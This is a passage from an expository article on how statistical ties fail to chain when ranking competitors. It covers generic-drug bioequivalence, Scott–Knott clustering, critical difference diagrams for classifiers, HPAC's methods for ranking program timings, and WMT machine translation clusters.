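A chain of equivalences limits how far apart its ends can be. If A is within 1 unit of B, and B is within 1 unit of C, then A is within 2 units of C. Each further step adds 1 unit to this limit.

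The same thing can happen with medicines. To win approval, the maker of a generic drug must usually show that the drug delivers about as much of the active substance to the blood as the original. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two amounts must lie between 80 and 125 per cent. If each product in a series met this standard only against the one before, the limits would multiply. True ratios to the original could range from 64 to 156 per cent after two steps, and from 26 to 381 per cent after six.

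Anderson and Hauck (1996), in *The transitivity of bioequivalence testing*, studied how much such drift is likely. A manufacturer may refine its product several times, testing each formulation against the last, before a generic maker tests its own against the latest version. When neighbouring formulations differ little or not at all, we can be fairly confident that products two or three steps apart are equivalent, but not products six steps apart. More powerful studies make the chain less reliable, because a large study can show equivalence even when the difference between products is near the limit, while a small one can do so only when the products look almost identical.

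Generic makers normally test against the original product, so any two generics are at most two steps apart. Hammami, De Padua and colleagues (2017), in *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence*, checked whether drift occurs in practice. They gave each of 700 volunteers the original and three generic versions of one of 14 drugs. On each of the main measures of total and peak concentration, only one of the 42 comparisons between generics failed to show equivalence. The ratios between products differed from 100 per cent by an average of at most 3.2 percentage points for total concentration and 5.4 for peak concentration. Equivalence chained in these cases because the products were much more alike than the rule requires. On a measure of how much of the drug entered the blood early on, however, two thirds of the comparisons between generics failed, as did two thirds of those with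 the original.

### Scott–Knott clustering

Plant breeders often need to decide which varieties to keep, and a variety marked "abc" is hard to classify as "keep" or "discard". In 1974 Alastair Scott and Martin Knott proposed a method that puts each treatment in exactly one group, called a cluster. *ScottKnott* (Jelihovschi, Faria and Allaman, 2014) describes the method and provides software for it.

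The method arranges the k averages in order and considers the k − 1 places where it could cut the row in two. For a cut that leaves k₁ averages on one side and k₂ on the other, it calculates

B = k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂) × (difference between the averages of the two sides)².

It takes the cut with the largest B, called B₀, and tests whether the two sides differ by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is

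λ = π/(2(π − 2)) × B₀/σ₀², or about 1.376 × B₀/σ₀².

Here σ₀² estimates the variance of a single average, assuming all the treatments are equal. It is (S + νs²)/(k + ν), where S is the sum of the squared deviations of the k averages from their overall average, and s is the standard error of an average, with ν degrees of freedom. If λ exceeds the 5 per cent threshold of a chi-squared distribution with k/(π − 2) degrees of freedom, the method keeps the cut and repeats the process on each side. Otherwise it treats the whole row as one cluster. The unusual constants allow for B₀ coming from the best of several cuts.

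For the plant weights, a cut between the control and treatment 2 gives B = 0.308, and a cut between treatment 1 and the control gives B = 0.255. The method uses the first cut because its B is larger. With s = 0.197 and ν = 27, σ₀² is 0.0475 and λ is 8.9, which is above the threshold of about 7.2, so the cut is kept. A further cut between treatment 1 and the control would give λ = 2.5, below the threshold of about 5.5 for two treatments. The clusters are therefore treatment 2 alone, and the control with treatment 1.

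This separates treatment 2 from the control, although Tukey's test ties them. The p-value for their difference is 0.198 in Tukey's test and 0.088 without adjusting for the number of pairs. The method tests whether the row as a whole divides into two parts, without comparing those two directly, and most of the evidence for a division comes from the difference between treatments 1 and 2.

In the running example, the two possible cuts are equally good because B is exactly halfway between A and C. If B scored 82.1 per cent, Scott–Knott would group it with A, and at 81.9 it would group it with C. The method can also put two scores that differ significantly in the same cluster. If the three scores were 84, 82.25 and 80.5, Tukey's test would separate the outer two, which are 3.5 points apart. But λ would be only 6.3, so Scott–Knott would leave all three in one cluster.

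Jelihovschi and colleagues warn that treatments in different clusters need not differ significantly. In their main example, a trial of 16 sorghum varieties, Tukey's test gives 12 varieties all three letters, abc, and finds a significant difference in only three of the 120 pairs. Scott–Knott divides the varieties into clusters of nine and seven, which separates 63 pairs. Tukey's test finds no significant difference between the two varieties on either side of the cut, both marked abc. A standard clustering method puts three varieties from the larger cluster in the other group, so the boundary also depends on the method.

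The clusters are convenient, and in simulations that Jelihovschi and colleagues cite, Scott–Knott detected true differences more often than Tukey's test. But the 5 per cent level applies to each cut, not to the whole procedure. The method rarely makes a cut when all the treatments are equal, but when some differ, it may separate two equal ones, and its false-alarm rate can then be well above 5 per cent. A breeder who must discard half the varieties anyway may accept this, but the clusters are misleading as evidence about particular pairs.

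### Critical difference diagrams

Researchers in machine learning often test several classifiers on many datasets. Accuracy on one dataset may not be comparable with accuracy on another, because some tasks are much harder. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, therefore recommends ranking the classifiers on each dataset and averaging the ranks. A Friedman test first checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a test by Peter Nemenyi compares every pair. Two classifiers differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

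CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

Here k is the number of classifiers and N is the number of datasets. The square root is the standard error of the difference between two classifiers' average ranks, assuming every ordering of the classifiers is equally likely on each dataset. The factor q adjusts for the number of pairs being compared, as Tukey's method does. At the 5 per cent level, q is 1.960 for two classifiers, 2.728 for five and 3.164 for ten.

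For five classifiers on 30 datasets, the critical difference is 2.728 × √(30/180) = 1.11. Suppose the average ranks are as follows, with 1 as the best possible:

| Classifier | Average rank | Classifiers from which it differs significantly |
|---|---|---|
| V | 2.0 | X, Y, Z |
| W | 2.8 | none |
| X | 3.2 | V |
| Y | 3.4 | V |
| Z | 3.6 | V |

The Friedman statistic is 19.2, well above its 5 per cent threshold of 9.5, so the analyst can compare pairs. V leads W by 0.8, which counts as a tie, but its lead of 1.2 over X is significant. W and Z are 0.8 apart, so W, X, Y and Z are all tied with one another.

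Demšar's critical difference diagram marks the average ranks on a scale and joins tied groups with thick bars. Here one bar would join V and W, and another would run from W to Z. The bars serve the same purpose as underlines. Because the same critical difference applies to every pair, the results form a semiorder, and the bars can show all of them.

Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. At the 10 per cent level, the basic version is significantly worse than two tuned versions, and a third tuned version ties with all the others. Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to conclude that the third version belongs to both groups, since it cannot come from two different populations. He concludes that the data are insufficient to say anything about it. This is a useful warning against reading the bars as statements of equality, but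 the third version may belong to neither group, because its true performance could lie between them.

No chain of ties can form if each tuned version is compared only with the basic one. This also reduces the number of comparisons from six to three, which lowers the critical difference. At the 5 per cent level, it is 1.25 for all pairs, which is more than any gap in the data. It falls to 1.16 for comparisons with the basic version alone, and one of the tuned versions is then significantly better than the basic one.

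### When a tie depends on the other competitors

*Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2016) describes a more serious problem. A classifier's rank on a dataset depends on which others are in the comparison, so adding or removing other classifiers can change whether the test finds a significant difference between two of them.

In Benavoli and colleagues' first example, A scores 50 per cent and B scores 80 per cent on ten datasets, and the scores are reversed on ten more. Compared on their own, the two are evenly matched, with a p-value of 1. The example then adds C, D and E. On the first ten datasets, all three score between A and B, so each of B's wins puts it four places ahead of A. On the other ten, none of them scores between A and B, so each of A's wins puts it only one place ahead of B. The average ranks of A and B now differ by 1.5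 places, more than the critical difference of 1.4, so B is significantly better according to the test.

This can happen without any intent to mislead. Suppose a researcher compares a new algorithm with an established rival and includes several weaker variants of the new one. When the new algorithm beats the rival, the variants often do too and fill the places between them. When the rival wins, it finishes only one place ahead of the new algorithm. Including the variants therefore increases the new algorithm's apparent lead.

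Other competitors can also hide a difference. In a second example, B is truly better than A and beats it on about 86 per cent of datasets. C, D and E are much better than both, so A and B nearly always take the last two places, and their average ranks differ by at most about 1. With 20 datasets and no allowance for multiple comparisons, the difference in average ranks must reach 0.98 to be significant, so B has to beat A on all 20. The test detects the difference only 4.6 per cent of the time. A sign test, which counts how often each one beats the other, needs 15 wins out of 20 and detects the difference 94 per cent of the time.

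The third example uses seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. Two of the classifiers are naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on probabilities, and hidden naive Bayes, a more elaborate version. These two can be compared alongside any two of the other five, which gives ten possible groups of four. The test finds a significant difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes in seven of the groups and a tie in the other three.

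Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of classifiers using only that pair's results, with a correction for the number of comparisons. They suggest the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives more weight to larger differences. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are compared. The correction still depends on the number of classifiers, as Tukey's threshold does, but no longer on how well the others perform.

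Because of this independence, separate tests can produce a cycle in which A is significantly better than B, B than C, and C than A. Average ranks prevent this by putting all the classifiers on one scale. Suppose three classifiers finish in the order A, B, C on 20 datasets, B, C, A on another 20 and C, A, B on a third 20. A beats B on 40 of the 60 datasets, B beats C on 40, and C beats A on 40. By the sign test, all three differences are significant, even after correction for three comparisons. The average ranks are all 2, so the three classifiers would be tied under Demšar's method. Even without a cycle, the results of separate tests may not fit on a diagram with bars, and may need letters instead.

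Demšar later joined Benavoli, Corani and Marco Zaffalon in arguing that the field should abandon significance tests. Their tutorial, *Time for a Change* (2017), recommends Bayesian methods, which estimate the probability that one classifier is better, that the other is better, and that the difference is too small to matter. These probabilities distinguish evidence that two classifiers are nearly equal from a lack of evidence, which a tie in a significance test does not. But an analyst who names a winner only when its probability exceeds 95 per cent has set a new threshold, and the pairs without a winner may still not chain.

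## Timing computer programs: three ways to turn overlapping intervals into ranks

Letters and bars allow a competitor to belong to two groups at once. Programmers who want to sort programs by speed often need exactly one rank for each program.

A computer can usually evaluate a formula in many ways. Sankaran and Bientinesi (2020), in *Discriminating Equivalent Algorithms via Relative Performance*, give an example from image restoration, Hᵀy + (I − HᵀH)x, where H is a large n-by-n matrix and x and y are lists of n numbers. A program that multiplies Hᵀ by H first needs on the order of n³ operations. Rewriting the formula as Hᵀ(y − Hx) + x gives the same answer in on the order of n² operations, because the program then multiplies matrices only by lists. Differences between programs are often much smaller, and a program's running time also varies from run to run, depending on what else the machine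 is doing.

Sankaran and Bientinesi timed three programs for a regression problem 500 times each. Two of them had almost the same spread of times. Ranking the programs by their fastest times must put one of these two first, but a new set of timings could easily reverse their order. When the researchers drew five timings per program at random, one of the two had the fastest time 55 times out of 100 and the other 45. They therefore rated each program as faster than, slower than or equivalent to each of the others, and merged the ranks of programs whose times overlapped heavily. The later paper by Sankaran and colleagues examines what happens to this merging when the ties do not chain.

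### Comparing the middle halves

Two programs are tied if the intervals containing the middle half of their timings, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, the program with the lower one beats the other, since less time is better. Because each program has an interval, the results always form an interval order.

This rule compares the middle half of each program's timings, which shows how much the program varies from run to run. Unlike a confidence interval for an average, this range does not shrink as the data accumulate. If two programs vary equally and their times follow a bell curve, their middle halves separate only when their averages differ by about 1.35 standard deviations. With a million timings of each, an analyst could be certain that one program is faster on average by a whole standard deviation, and the two would still tie under this rule.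 The rule suits someone who wants a program that is noticeably faster on a typical run, but more timings will not necessarily break a tie.

With few timings, the rule errs in the other direction and can separate programs that are equally fast. Two programs whose timings follow the same bell curve would have separate middle halves about a third of the time with three runs each, 21 per cent with five, and about 4 per cent with ten. The rule does not limit the rate of false alarms, as a significance test does at 5 per cent.

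### Four programs, three rankings

HPAC, the research group that publishes software for ranking programs in this way, illustrates the problem with simulated timings. There are four programs with five timings each, shown here in milliseconds and relabelled to match the running example:

| Program | Middle half of its timings | Programs it beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 295.2 to 299.2 | C, D |
| B | 297.2 to 304.4 | D |
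| C | 300.5 to 308.8 | D |
| D | 339.0 to 346.0 | none |

D is clearly last. The other three repeat the pattern of the three language models, and there is something to be said for each of three rankings:

- A, B and C share first place, with D second. No tie is overruled, and B connects A to C.
- A and B share first place, C is second and D third. Nothing beats B, so there is no reason to deny it first place, whereas A beats C.
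- A is first, B and C share second place, and D is third. B, like C, beats only D, while A also beats C.

HPAC drew the timings of A, B and C from the same distribution, so the first ranking is correct and A's win over C is a false alarm. An analyst with only the timings could not know that, because three programs whose speeds really were evenly spaced would typically produce the same verdicts.

### What makes a ranking reasonable

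As the opening section showed, no ranking can give tied programs the same rank and programs that differ different ranks. Three weaker conditions are possible to meet, and they single out exactly these three rankings of A, B, C and D:

1. No program ranks behind one that it beats.
2. Any two programs in the same rank are tied, or a chain of ties within that rank connects them.
3. For each rank and the one after it, at least one program in the better rank beats at least one in the worse.

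Condition 1 rules out putting C ahead of A. Condition 2 keeps D separate from the others, because D ties with none of them. Without condition 2, an analyst could satisfy the other two by putting every program in a single rank, whatever the timings. Condition 3 rules out giving A, B and C a rank each, because the only comparison between A's rank and B's rank would be a tie.

Conditions 2 and 3 relax the two conflicting demands. Programs that differ may share a rank if a chain of ties connects them, and tied programs may have different ranks if some other pair justifies the boundary between those ranks.

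### The longest-chain method

HPAC's software offers three methods for choosing a ranking. One gives each program a rank according to the longest chain of better programs above it:

1. Put every program that nothing beats in first place.
2. Set those programs aside, and put every remaining program that nothing else remaining beats in second place.
3. Continue until no programs are left.

Nothing beats A or B, so they share first place. Once A and B are removed, nothing beats C, so C comes second and D third. The longest chain ending at D runs from A to C to D. B also beats D, but the chain from B directly to D is shorter.

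This method never gives two programs the same rank if one beat the other, because the loser would have a longer chain above it. Which tied programs it separates depends on where the counting starts. Counting up from the bottom, starting with the programs that beat nothing, gives the third of the reasonable rankings, with D again last, B and C sharing the rank above it, and A alone at the top.

In Luce's coffee example, the ranks depend on which end we start from. Suppose again that the drinker notices only differences of more than 100 steps. If we start from the least sweet cup, the ranks are cups 0 to 100, 101 to 201, 202 to 302 and 303 to 400. If we start from the sweetest, they are cups 0 to 97, 98 to 198, 199 to 299 and 300 to 400. Cups 100 and 101 have different ranks in the first list but the same rank in the second.

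### The merging method

The merging method, the default in HPAC's software, orders the programs so that none comes after a program it beats. It then gives neighbours the same rank if they are tied and separate ranks if they differ. The four programs are ordered A, B, C, D. A ties with B and B ties with C, so those three share a rank. C and D differ, so D gets a separate rank.

The result depends on the order in which the programs are lined up. The order B, A, C, D would also respect every win, but it would put A next to C. Cutting between them would leave B and A in first place and C in second, as in the longest-chain method. This problem doesn't arise when one threshold applies to every pair and the programs are lined up by score, because a tie between two programs then implies a tie between any two that stand between them. When the intervals have different lengths, the order by score may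 not be the only sensible one.

### The connected-ties method

The third method uses the tie graph, in which a line joins each pair of tied programs. Programs get the same rank if they are connected, directly or through other programs. A, B and C are connected, so they share a rank, while D is not connected to them and gets a different one.

The parts always fall into a clear order. Suppose X belongs to one part and beats Y in another, and Y ties with Z. X and Z cannot tie, since that would connect the two parts. Z cannot beat X either, because it would then also beat Y, and Y and Z tie. So X beats Z. Repeating this argument, we find that everything in X's part beats everything in Y's.

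No ranking that meets the three conditions can have fewer ranks than this, because condition 2 forbids a rank from including programs in different parts. The method also preserves every tie, but it can discard any number of wins. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, where ties connect the top thirty entries, it would put all thirty in one rank despite 194 significant differences. It would also put all 401 cups of coffee in one rank.

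### Ten programs with three timings each

HPAC's *PartialRankerDFG*, a guide to the longest-chain method, tests that method on ten simulated programs. Five have an average time of 200 milliseconds and five of 300, each with a standard deviation of 20, so the two groups are far apart. But each program runs only three times. The method should find two ranks but finds four, splitting the fast programs into groups of four and one, and the slow programs into groups of two and three.

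With three timings, two equally fast programs have a one-in-three chance of appearing to differ. Each group of five contains ten pairs, so it is likely to produce about three false alarms. In the longest-chain method, a single false alarm is enough to create an extra rank, and it also lowers the rank of every program that the demoted program beats.

The other two methods tolerate false alarms better because ties with other programs can still hold a group together. HPAC recommends them when the analyst expects well-separated groups but has too few timings to measure the middle halves accurately. In HPAC's second set of simulated timings from the same two distributions, the connected-ties method recovered the two groups of five exactly, but the merging method did not reach the minimum of two ranks.

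### One erratic program

A false tie does more damage than a false alarm when ties determine the ranks. HPAC's *Special cases* demonstrates this with six consistent programs and an erratic one. The consistent programs average 200, 250, 300, 350, 400 and 450 milliseconds, each with a standard deviation of 20, and the middle halves of their timings do not overlap. The erratic program, E, averages 350 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 270, so the middle half of its timings overlaps all the others.

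| Method | Ranking of programs 1 to 6 and E | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chain | 1 and E; 2; 3; 4; 5; 6 | 6 |
| Merging | 1, 2 and E; 3; 4; 5; 6 | 5 |
| Connected ties | all seven together | 1 |

Without E, all three methods would give each program its own rank. Adding E makes the connected-ties method discard 15 clear differences between the other six. A poorly measured competitor would have the same effect on a leaderboard based on confidence intervals. For instance, the language model that answered only 50 questions would share a rank with the three models it tied with, even though they scored 90, 80 and 70 per cent. The evaluator could shorten that model's interval by asking it more questions. Timing E more often would not shorten the middle half of its times, because E's running time varies widely from one run to the next.

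The longest-chain method gives the other six programs different ranks, but it puts E in first place beside a program that is 150 milliseconds faster on average, because no program beats E. A program can therefore get a better rank by being less consistent. Counting from the bottom would treat E just as arbitrarily, since E beats no program and would share last place with program 6.

HPAC's guide to the method includes a smaller case of the same kind, with 20 timings for each of four programs. Three programs average 200, 220 and 240 milliseconds, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the fourth averages 230 with a standard deviation of 50. The fourth ties with all the others, so it shares first place with the fastest program, while the 220-millisecond program comes second.

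### A steadily rising series

The longest-chain method found more ranks than the others in both of these cases, but it does not always find as many as the conditions allow. In another of HPAC's special cases, five programs become gradually slower and more consistent. The intervals below are the middle halves of the distributions from which HPAC drew the timings:

| Program | Average (standard deviation), in milliseconds | Middle half | Programs it beats |
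|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 (40) | 173.0 to 227.0 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 210 (30) | 189.8 to 230.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 220 (20) | 206.5 to 233.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 235 (10) | 228.3 to 241.7 | none |
| 5 | 245 (5) | 241.6 to 248.4 | none |

Each program ties with the next, so the merging and connected-ties methods put all five in one rank. The longest-chain method puts programs 1, 2 and 3 in first place and programs 4 and 5 in second.

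The verdicts in the table would also support three ranks: program 1, then programs 2, 3 and 4, then program 5. Program 1 beats program 4, which justifies the first boundary, and programs 2 and 3 beat program 5, which justifies the second. Ties connect the three programs in the middle. Three ranks are possible even though no chain of wins is longer than two programs, because different pairs can justify the two boundaries. The longest-chain method cannot produce this ranking because it requires every program below first place to lose to a program in the rank directly above.

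This finer ranking separates program 1 from programs 2 and 3 despite their ties. It also separates programs 4 and 5, which the longest-chain method groups together. A ranking with more ranks is not necessarily better.

### Counting a tie as half a place

*MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark that compares methods on long artificial series of measurements over time, avoids groups altogether. For each dataset, a method's rank is 1, plus one place for every method that beats it by more than the noise level, plus half a place for every method within the noise level. With a noise level of 1 and scores of 1.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, the ranks are:

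- A: 1 + 0 + ½ × 1 = 1.5
- B: 1 + 0 + ½ × 2 = 2
- C: 1 + 1 + ½ × 1 = 2.5

The formula depends only on the number of wins, losses and ties, so it doesn't require arranging the programs in a line or choosing whether to count from the top or the bottom. A winner always gets a better rank than the loser, because it beats the loser and everything the loser beats, and anything that beats the winner also beats the loser.

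For the seven programs above, the formula would give the six consistent ones ranks of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, and E a rank of 4. This would keep the other six in the same order and put E in the middle, which is fair because we can learn so little about it from the timings.

The drawback is that tied competitors usually get different ranks. A, B and C each get their own rank, which violates condition 3. This matters little if the ranks are only used to compute an average, as in a benchmark with many datasets, but it matters more if someone reads the ranks for a single dataset as a list of who is better than whom.

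*MarathonTS* also indicates how often ties fail to chain. In its main run, 28.5 per cent of the pairs of methods compared on a dataset tied. Another 11.7 per cent did not tie, even though a third method tied with both members of the pair. These made up about one in six of the pairs that did not tie. In a repeat run, the two percentages were 26.9 and 10.3.

### Trying several interval widths

Using the middle half of the timings is arbitrary. An analyst could compare the middle 40 or 20 per cent instead, which would produce fewer ties. Sankaran and colleagues suggest computing rankings at several widths and choosing the one closest to the average.

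HPAC's example has four programs. P, Q and R average 198, 200 and 216 milliseconds, each with a standard deviation of 10, and S averages 209 with a standard deviation of 3. When each interval covers the middle half of a program's timings, R's interval slightly overlaps those of the faster programs. The longest-chain method then puts P, Q and R together in first place, although one would expect P and Q to rank ahead of both R and S. S comes second, despite being faster than R on average, because its timings are consistent enough for another program to beat it.

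| Share of timings in the interval | P | Q | R | S | Average distance from the mean ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 50 per cent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Middle 40 per cent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Middle 30 per cent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Middle 20 per cent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.625 |
| Mean rank | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.25 | |

For each width, the last column gives the average distance between the four programs' ranks and their mean ranks. For the middle 40 per cent, the distances are 0, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The widths of 40 and 30 per cent have the lowest average and give the same expected ranking, with P and Q first and R and S second.

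This protects the ranking from an accidental overlap at one width, but the analyst's choice of widths can still determine the result. If the analyst added three even narrower intervals that gave the same ranks as the middle 20 per cent, the mean ranks would move towards those ranks and the procedure would select the three-rank list. The procedure also needs a ranking method at each width, so it cannot determine which of the three methods to use.

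### Choosing a ranking for a purpose

The number of reasonable rankings grows quickly. Suppose ten programs are ordered by speed, and each ties only with its immediate neighbours. The connected-ties method gives one rank, and the longest-chain method gives five ranks of two programs. In total, 193 rankings satisfy the conditions, some with as many as seven ranks. The conditions exclude indefensible rankings but do not determine which of the remaining ones to choose.

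Sankaran and Bientinesi suggest using the fastest group as a shortlist, from which a programmer might choose the program that consumes the least energy. The longest-chain method is clearly better for this because its first rank consists of exactly those programs that no other program beats, so the programmer cannot pick one that is noticeably slower than an available alternative. With the connected-ties method, the program that consumes the least energy might be linked to the fastest only by a long chain of ties, and so could be noticeably slower. The longest-chain shortlist can include programs with erratic running times, so a programmer who needs reliable timing should check for that separately.

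To find out why some programs are slow, a programmer needs groups that reflect how the programs work. HPAC's *Applications in Root Cause Analysis* describes a case in which Linnea, a compiler that turns formulas into code, produced 100 programs for the same regression problem. The researchers ran each program ten times and kept the ten programs whose average time was at most 1.2 times that of the fastest. The merging method divided these into a faster and a slower group of five programs each.

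The researchers then drew a diagram of the library routines the programs call, in order. They coloured routines and steps green if only the faster group used them and red if only the slower group did. Only programs in the faster group used a routine for multiplying two matrices. The slower programs instead used QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones.

Ranking by median time did not reveal this. The right cut-off was between the five fastest programs and the other five, but the medians alone did not show that. When the researchers instead compared the single fastest program with the other nine, or the top four with the other six, some of the fast programs were grouped with the slow ones, and the diagram no longer showed the cause.

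The difference in routines between programs on either side of the boundary is also evidence, from outside the timings, that the boundary is not an accident of the ranking method. But with only ten programs and many routines to compare, some differences will coincide with a boundary by chance, so a programmer would still want to change the suspect routine and time the program again.

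## Machine translation contests: clusters of systems

WMT is a yearly machine translation contest that began as a workshop in 2006. People judge the entries, and the organisers publish a ranking for each language pair. Many systems tie because the judgments are noisy. The organisers have changed their ranking method several times, and they now give each system a range of ranks and place it in exactly one cluster of systems.

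### From win rates to rank ranges

In the early contests, judges compared several translations of the same sentence and could call two equally good. The organisers scored a system by the share of comparisons in which judges rated it at least as good as the other system. In 2011 the computational linguist Ondřej Bojar and colleagues objected that this counts a tie as a win. A system with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses would score 60 per cent, and one with 50 wins and 50 losses would score 50 per cent, although each wins half of the comparisons that have a winner. In 2012 Adam Lopez looked for the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise results, and in some cases this order was surprisingly different from the published one.

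Philipp Koehn simulated such contests in the same year to find out how far their ranks could be trusted. From 2013 the organisers published ranges, which they obtained by resampling:

1. Draw as many judgments as the contest collected, at random and with replacement, so that some judgments appear several times and others not at all.
2. Rank the systems on this sample.
3. Repeat many times, and drop the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of each system's ranks. The rest form its rank range.
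4. Put systems with overlapping ranges in the same cluster.

If models A, B and C score 84, 82 and 80 per cent, each with a standard error of 1 point, A would come second in about 8 per cent of the samples. B would come first in about 8 per cent and third in about as many. A would hardly ever come third, and C would hardly ever come first. The ranges are therefore 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C, and all three models share a cluster.

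The rank ranges of A and C overlap at rank 2 even though A is significantly better than C, so overlapping ranges do not imply a tie. A range found this way also does not reliably contain the system's true rank. A more cautious interval is needed for that.

### Where to put the boundaries

By 2016 judges were giving each translation a score from 0 to 100. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) describes how the organisers adjusted the scores for strict and lenient judges, averaged them for each system and formed clusters with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test. This test checks whether one system's scores tend to be higher than another's. The strict form of the clustering rule puts a boundary only where every system above it is significantly better than every system below it.

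If wins are transitive, the strict rule groups systems into the connected components of the tie graph, as the connected-ties method does for timing programs. This is because no tie can cross a cluster boundary, and every system in one component beats every system in the next. Like the connected-ties method, the strict rule is vulnerable to a single badly measured competitor.

Before 2025 the organisers also derived rank ranges by counting pairwise wins and losses. A system's best rank was one plus the number of systems that beat it, and its worst rank was the total number of systems minus the number it beat. In the running example, A has one win and no losses, so its range is 1 to 3 − 1, or 1–2. B gets 1–3 and C gets 2–3, as with resampling. If wins chain, each range contains exactly the ranks that the system can have in a full order that respects every win, and merging overlapping ranges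 gives the same clusters as the strict rule.

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, changed the ranges. They list the systems by average score. The range of the system in place i starts as i alone and grows upwards until it reaches a system that differs significantly, then downwards in the same way. Its ends are

- best rank: 1 + the place of the nearest system above that is significantly better, or 1 if there is none;
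- worst rank: the place of the nearest system below that is significantly worse, minus 1, or the last place if there is none.

The clusters are the finest division in which no range from one cluster overlaps a range from another.

The running example comes out the same under this rule. The rules can disagree when some systems' scores are less precise than others', as with these four systems, compared by the 5 per cent test for independent scores:

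| System | Score | Standard error | Beats | Range by counting | Range by the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 84.0 | 1.7 | R | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| Q | 83.5 | 0.5 | R, S | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| R | 80.0 | 0.5 | none | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| S | 79.5 | 1.7 | none | 2–4 | 3–4 |

P and S are 4.5 points apart, but the threshold for that pair is 4.71, so they tie. The strict rule allows no boundary between tied systems, and a chain of ties from Q to P to S to R puts all four in one cluster. Counting gives the same result. Under the 2025 rule, however, P's range stops at R, which P beats, so it never reaches S. S's range stops at Q for the same reason. This rule therefore groups P with Q and R with S, which puts a boundary between P and S even though they tie.

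That boundary is defensible because three of the four comparisons across it are significant. But readers cannot tell from the published ranges that P and S tie. If a single threshold applies to every pair, the systems that tie with a given system are all next to it in the list, and the three rules agree.

### The 2025 results

The 2025 contest had human judges for 16 language pairs. People could not judge every entry, so the organisers used automatic scores to select about 18 systems for each pair, giving some priority to smaller, openly available ones. The judges also evaluated human translations in all but one pair. For 14 pairs, they marked the errors in each segment, usually a paragraph, and then scored the segment from 0 to 100. For the other two, they only classified the errors, and a formula turned these into a score. The organisers compared systems at the 5 per cent significance level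 with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the difference between two systems' scores on each segment.

Grouping the published ranges by the 2025 rule gives from 3 to 14 clusters per language pair. Four of the results are:

| Language pair | Entrants | Clusters | Top cluster | Largest cluster | Significant differences inside clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 19 | 3 | 1 | 17 | 21 to 104 of 136 pairs |
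| Czech to Ukrainian | 19 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 to 18 of 46 pairs |
| English to Italian | 18 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 to 5 of 26 pairs |
| English to Icelandic | 19 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 7 pairs |

The last column often gives limits instead of a single number because a range stops at the first significant difference in each direction. A system ties with every other system inside its range and differs significantly from the first one beyond each end, but the range doesn't show whether it differs significantly from systems farther away. In the large English-to-Chinese cluster, the ranges establish 32 ties and 21 significant differences and leave 83 pairs undetermined. Many of the undetermined pairs must differ significantly, since they include systems as far apart as Shy-hunyuan-MT, which scored 88.2, and RuZh, which scored 75.7.

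The top cluster for Czech to Ukrainian has the same pattern as the running example. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 92.9 (rank range 1–2), GPT-4.1 scores 92.1 (1–3) and Shy-hunyuan-MT scores 91.8 (2–3). Gemini is significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but both tie with GPT-4.1, so all three share first place. If GPT-4.1 had not taken part, Gemini would have won alone with the same translations and the same judgments. In the top cluster for English to Italian, by contrast, all four systems tie with one another.

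Two ties keep the 17-system English-to-Chinese cluster from splitting. The translation system UvA-MT, with 83.4, is significantly better than the human translation just below it, with 82.1. The merging method for programs, which cuts wherever neighbours differ, would put a boundary between them. But two systems above UvA-MT, Qwen3-235B with 84.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 83.8, tie with the human translation. If both of those comparisons had been significant, the cluster would have split into groups of nine and eight.

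The clusters alone would therefore put Gemini level with Shy-hunyuan-MT, just behind the winner. But Gemini's range of 6–11 shows that it differs significantly from the system in fifth place.

The same results contain a larger gap that counts as a tie and a smaller one that is significant. DeepSeek-V3, with 85.0, is significantly better than Gemini but ties with UvA-MT, which has a lower score than Gemini. The signed-rank test ranks the differences on individual segments by size and uses those ranks in place of the sizes, so a few disastrous translations can lower a system's average a lot with little effect on the test. The earlier proof that "significantly better" is transitive does not cover this test, because it assumed a test that compares average scores. If A beats B and B beats C on the signed-rank test, A will usually beat C, but the organisers would have to check.

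### More clusters from the same systems

English to Icelandic has 14 clusters largely because its entrants' scores range so widely, from 87.5 to 10.5. The scores for English to Chinese range only from 88.4 to 70.5. The quality of the judgments also affects the number of clusters. On segments that all the annotators scored, the correlation between two annotators averaged 0.69 for Icelandic and 0.23 for Chinese.

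*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares human evaluations of the same translations from eight systems. WMT's own annotations divide the systems into two clusters, one of which contains seven of them. A new set of annotations by the same method gives six clusters, and the study's proposed method gives seven. Systems that share a cluster in one evaluation can thus be separate in another.

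The clusters also depend on which automatic measure is used. Marie (2022), in *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task*, tested all pairs of systems in the 2022 contest with three automatic measures. For English to Russian, a cluster of systems was similar under BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a human translation. Almost all of them differed significantly under COMET, a neural network that predicts human scores.

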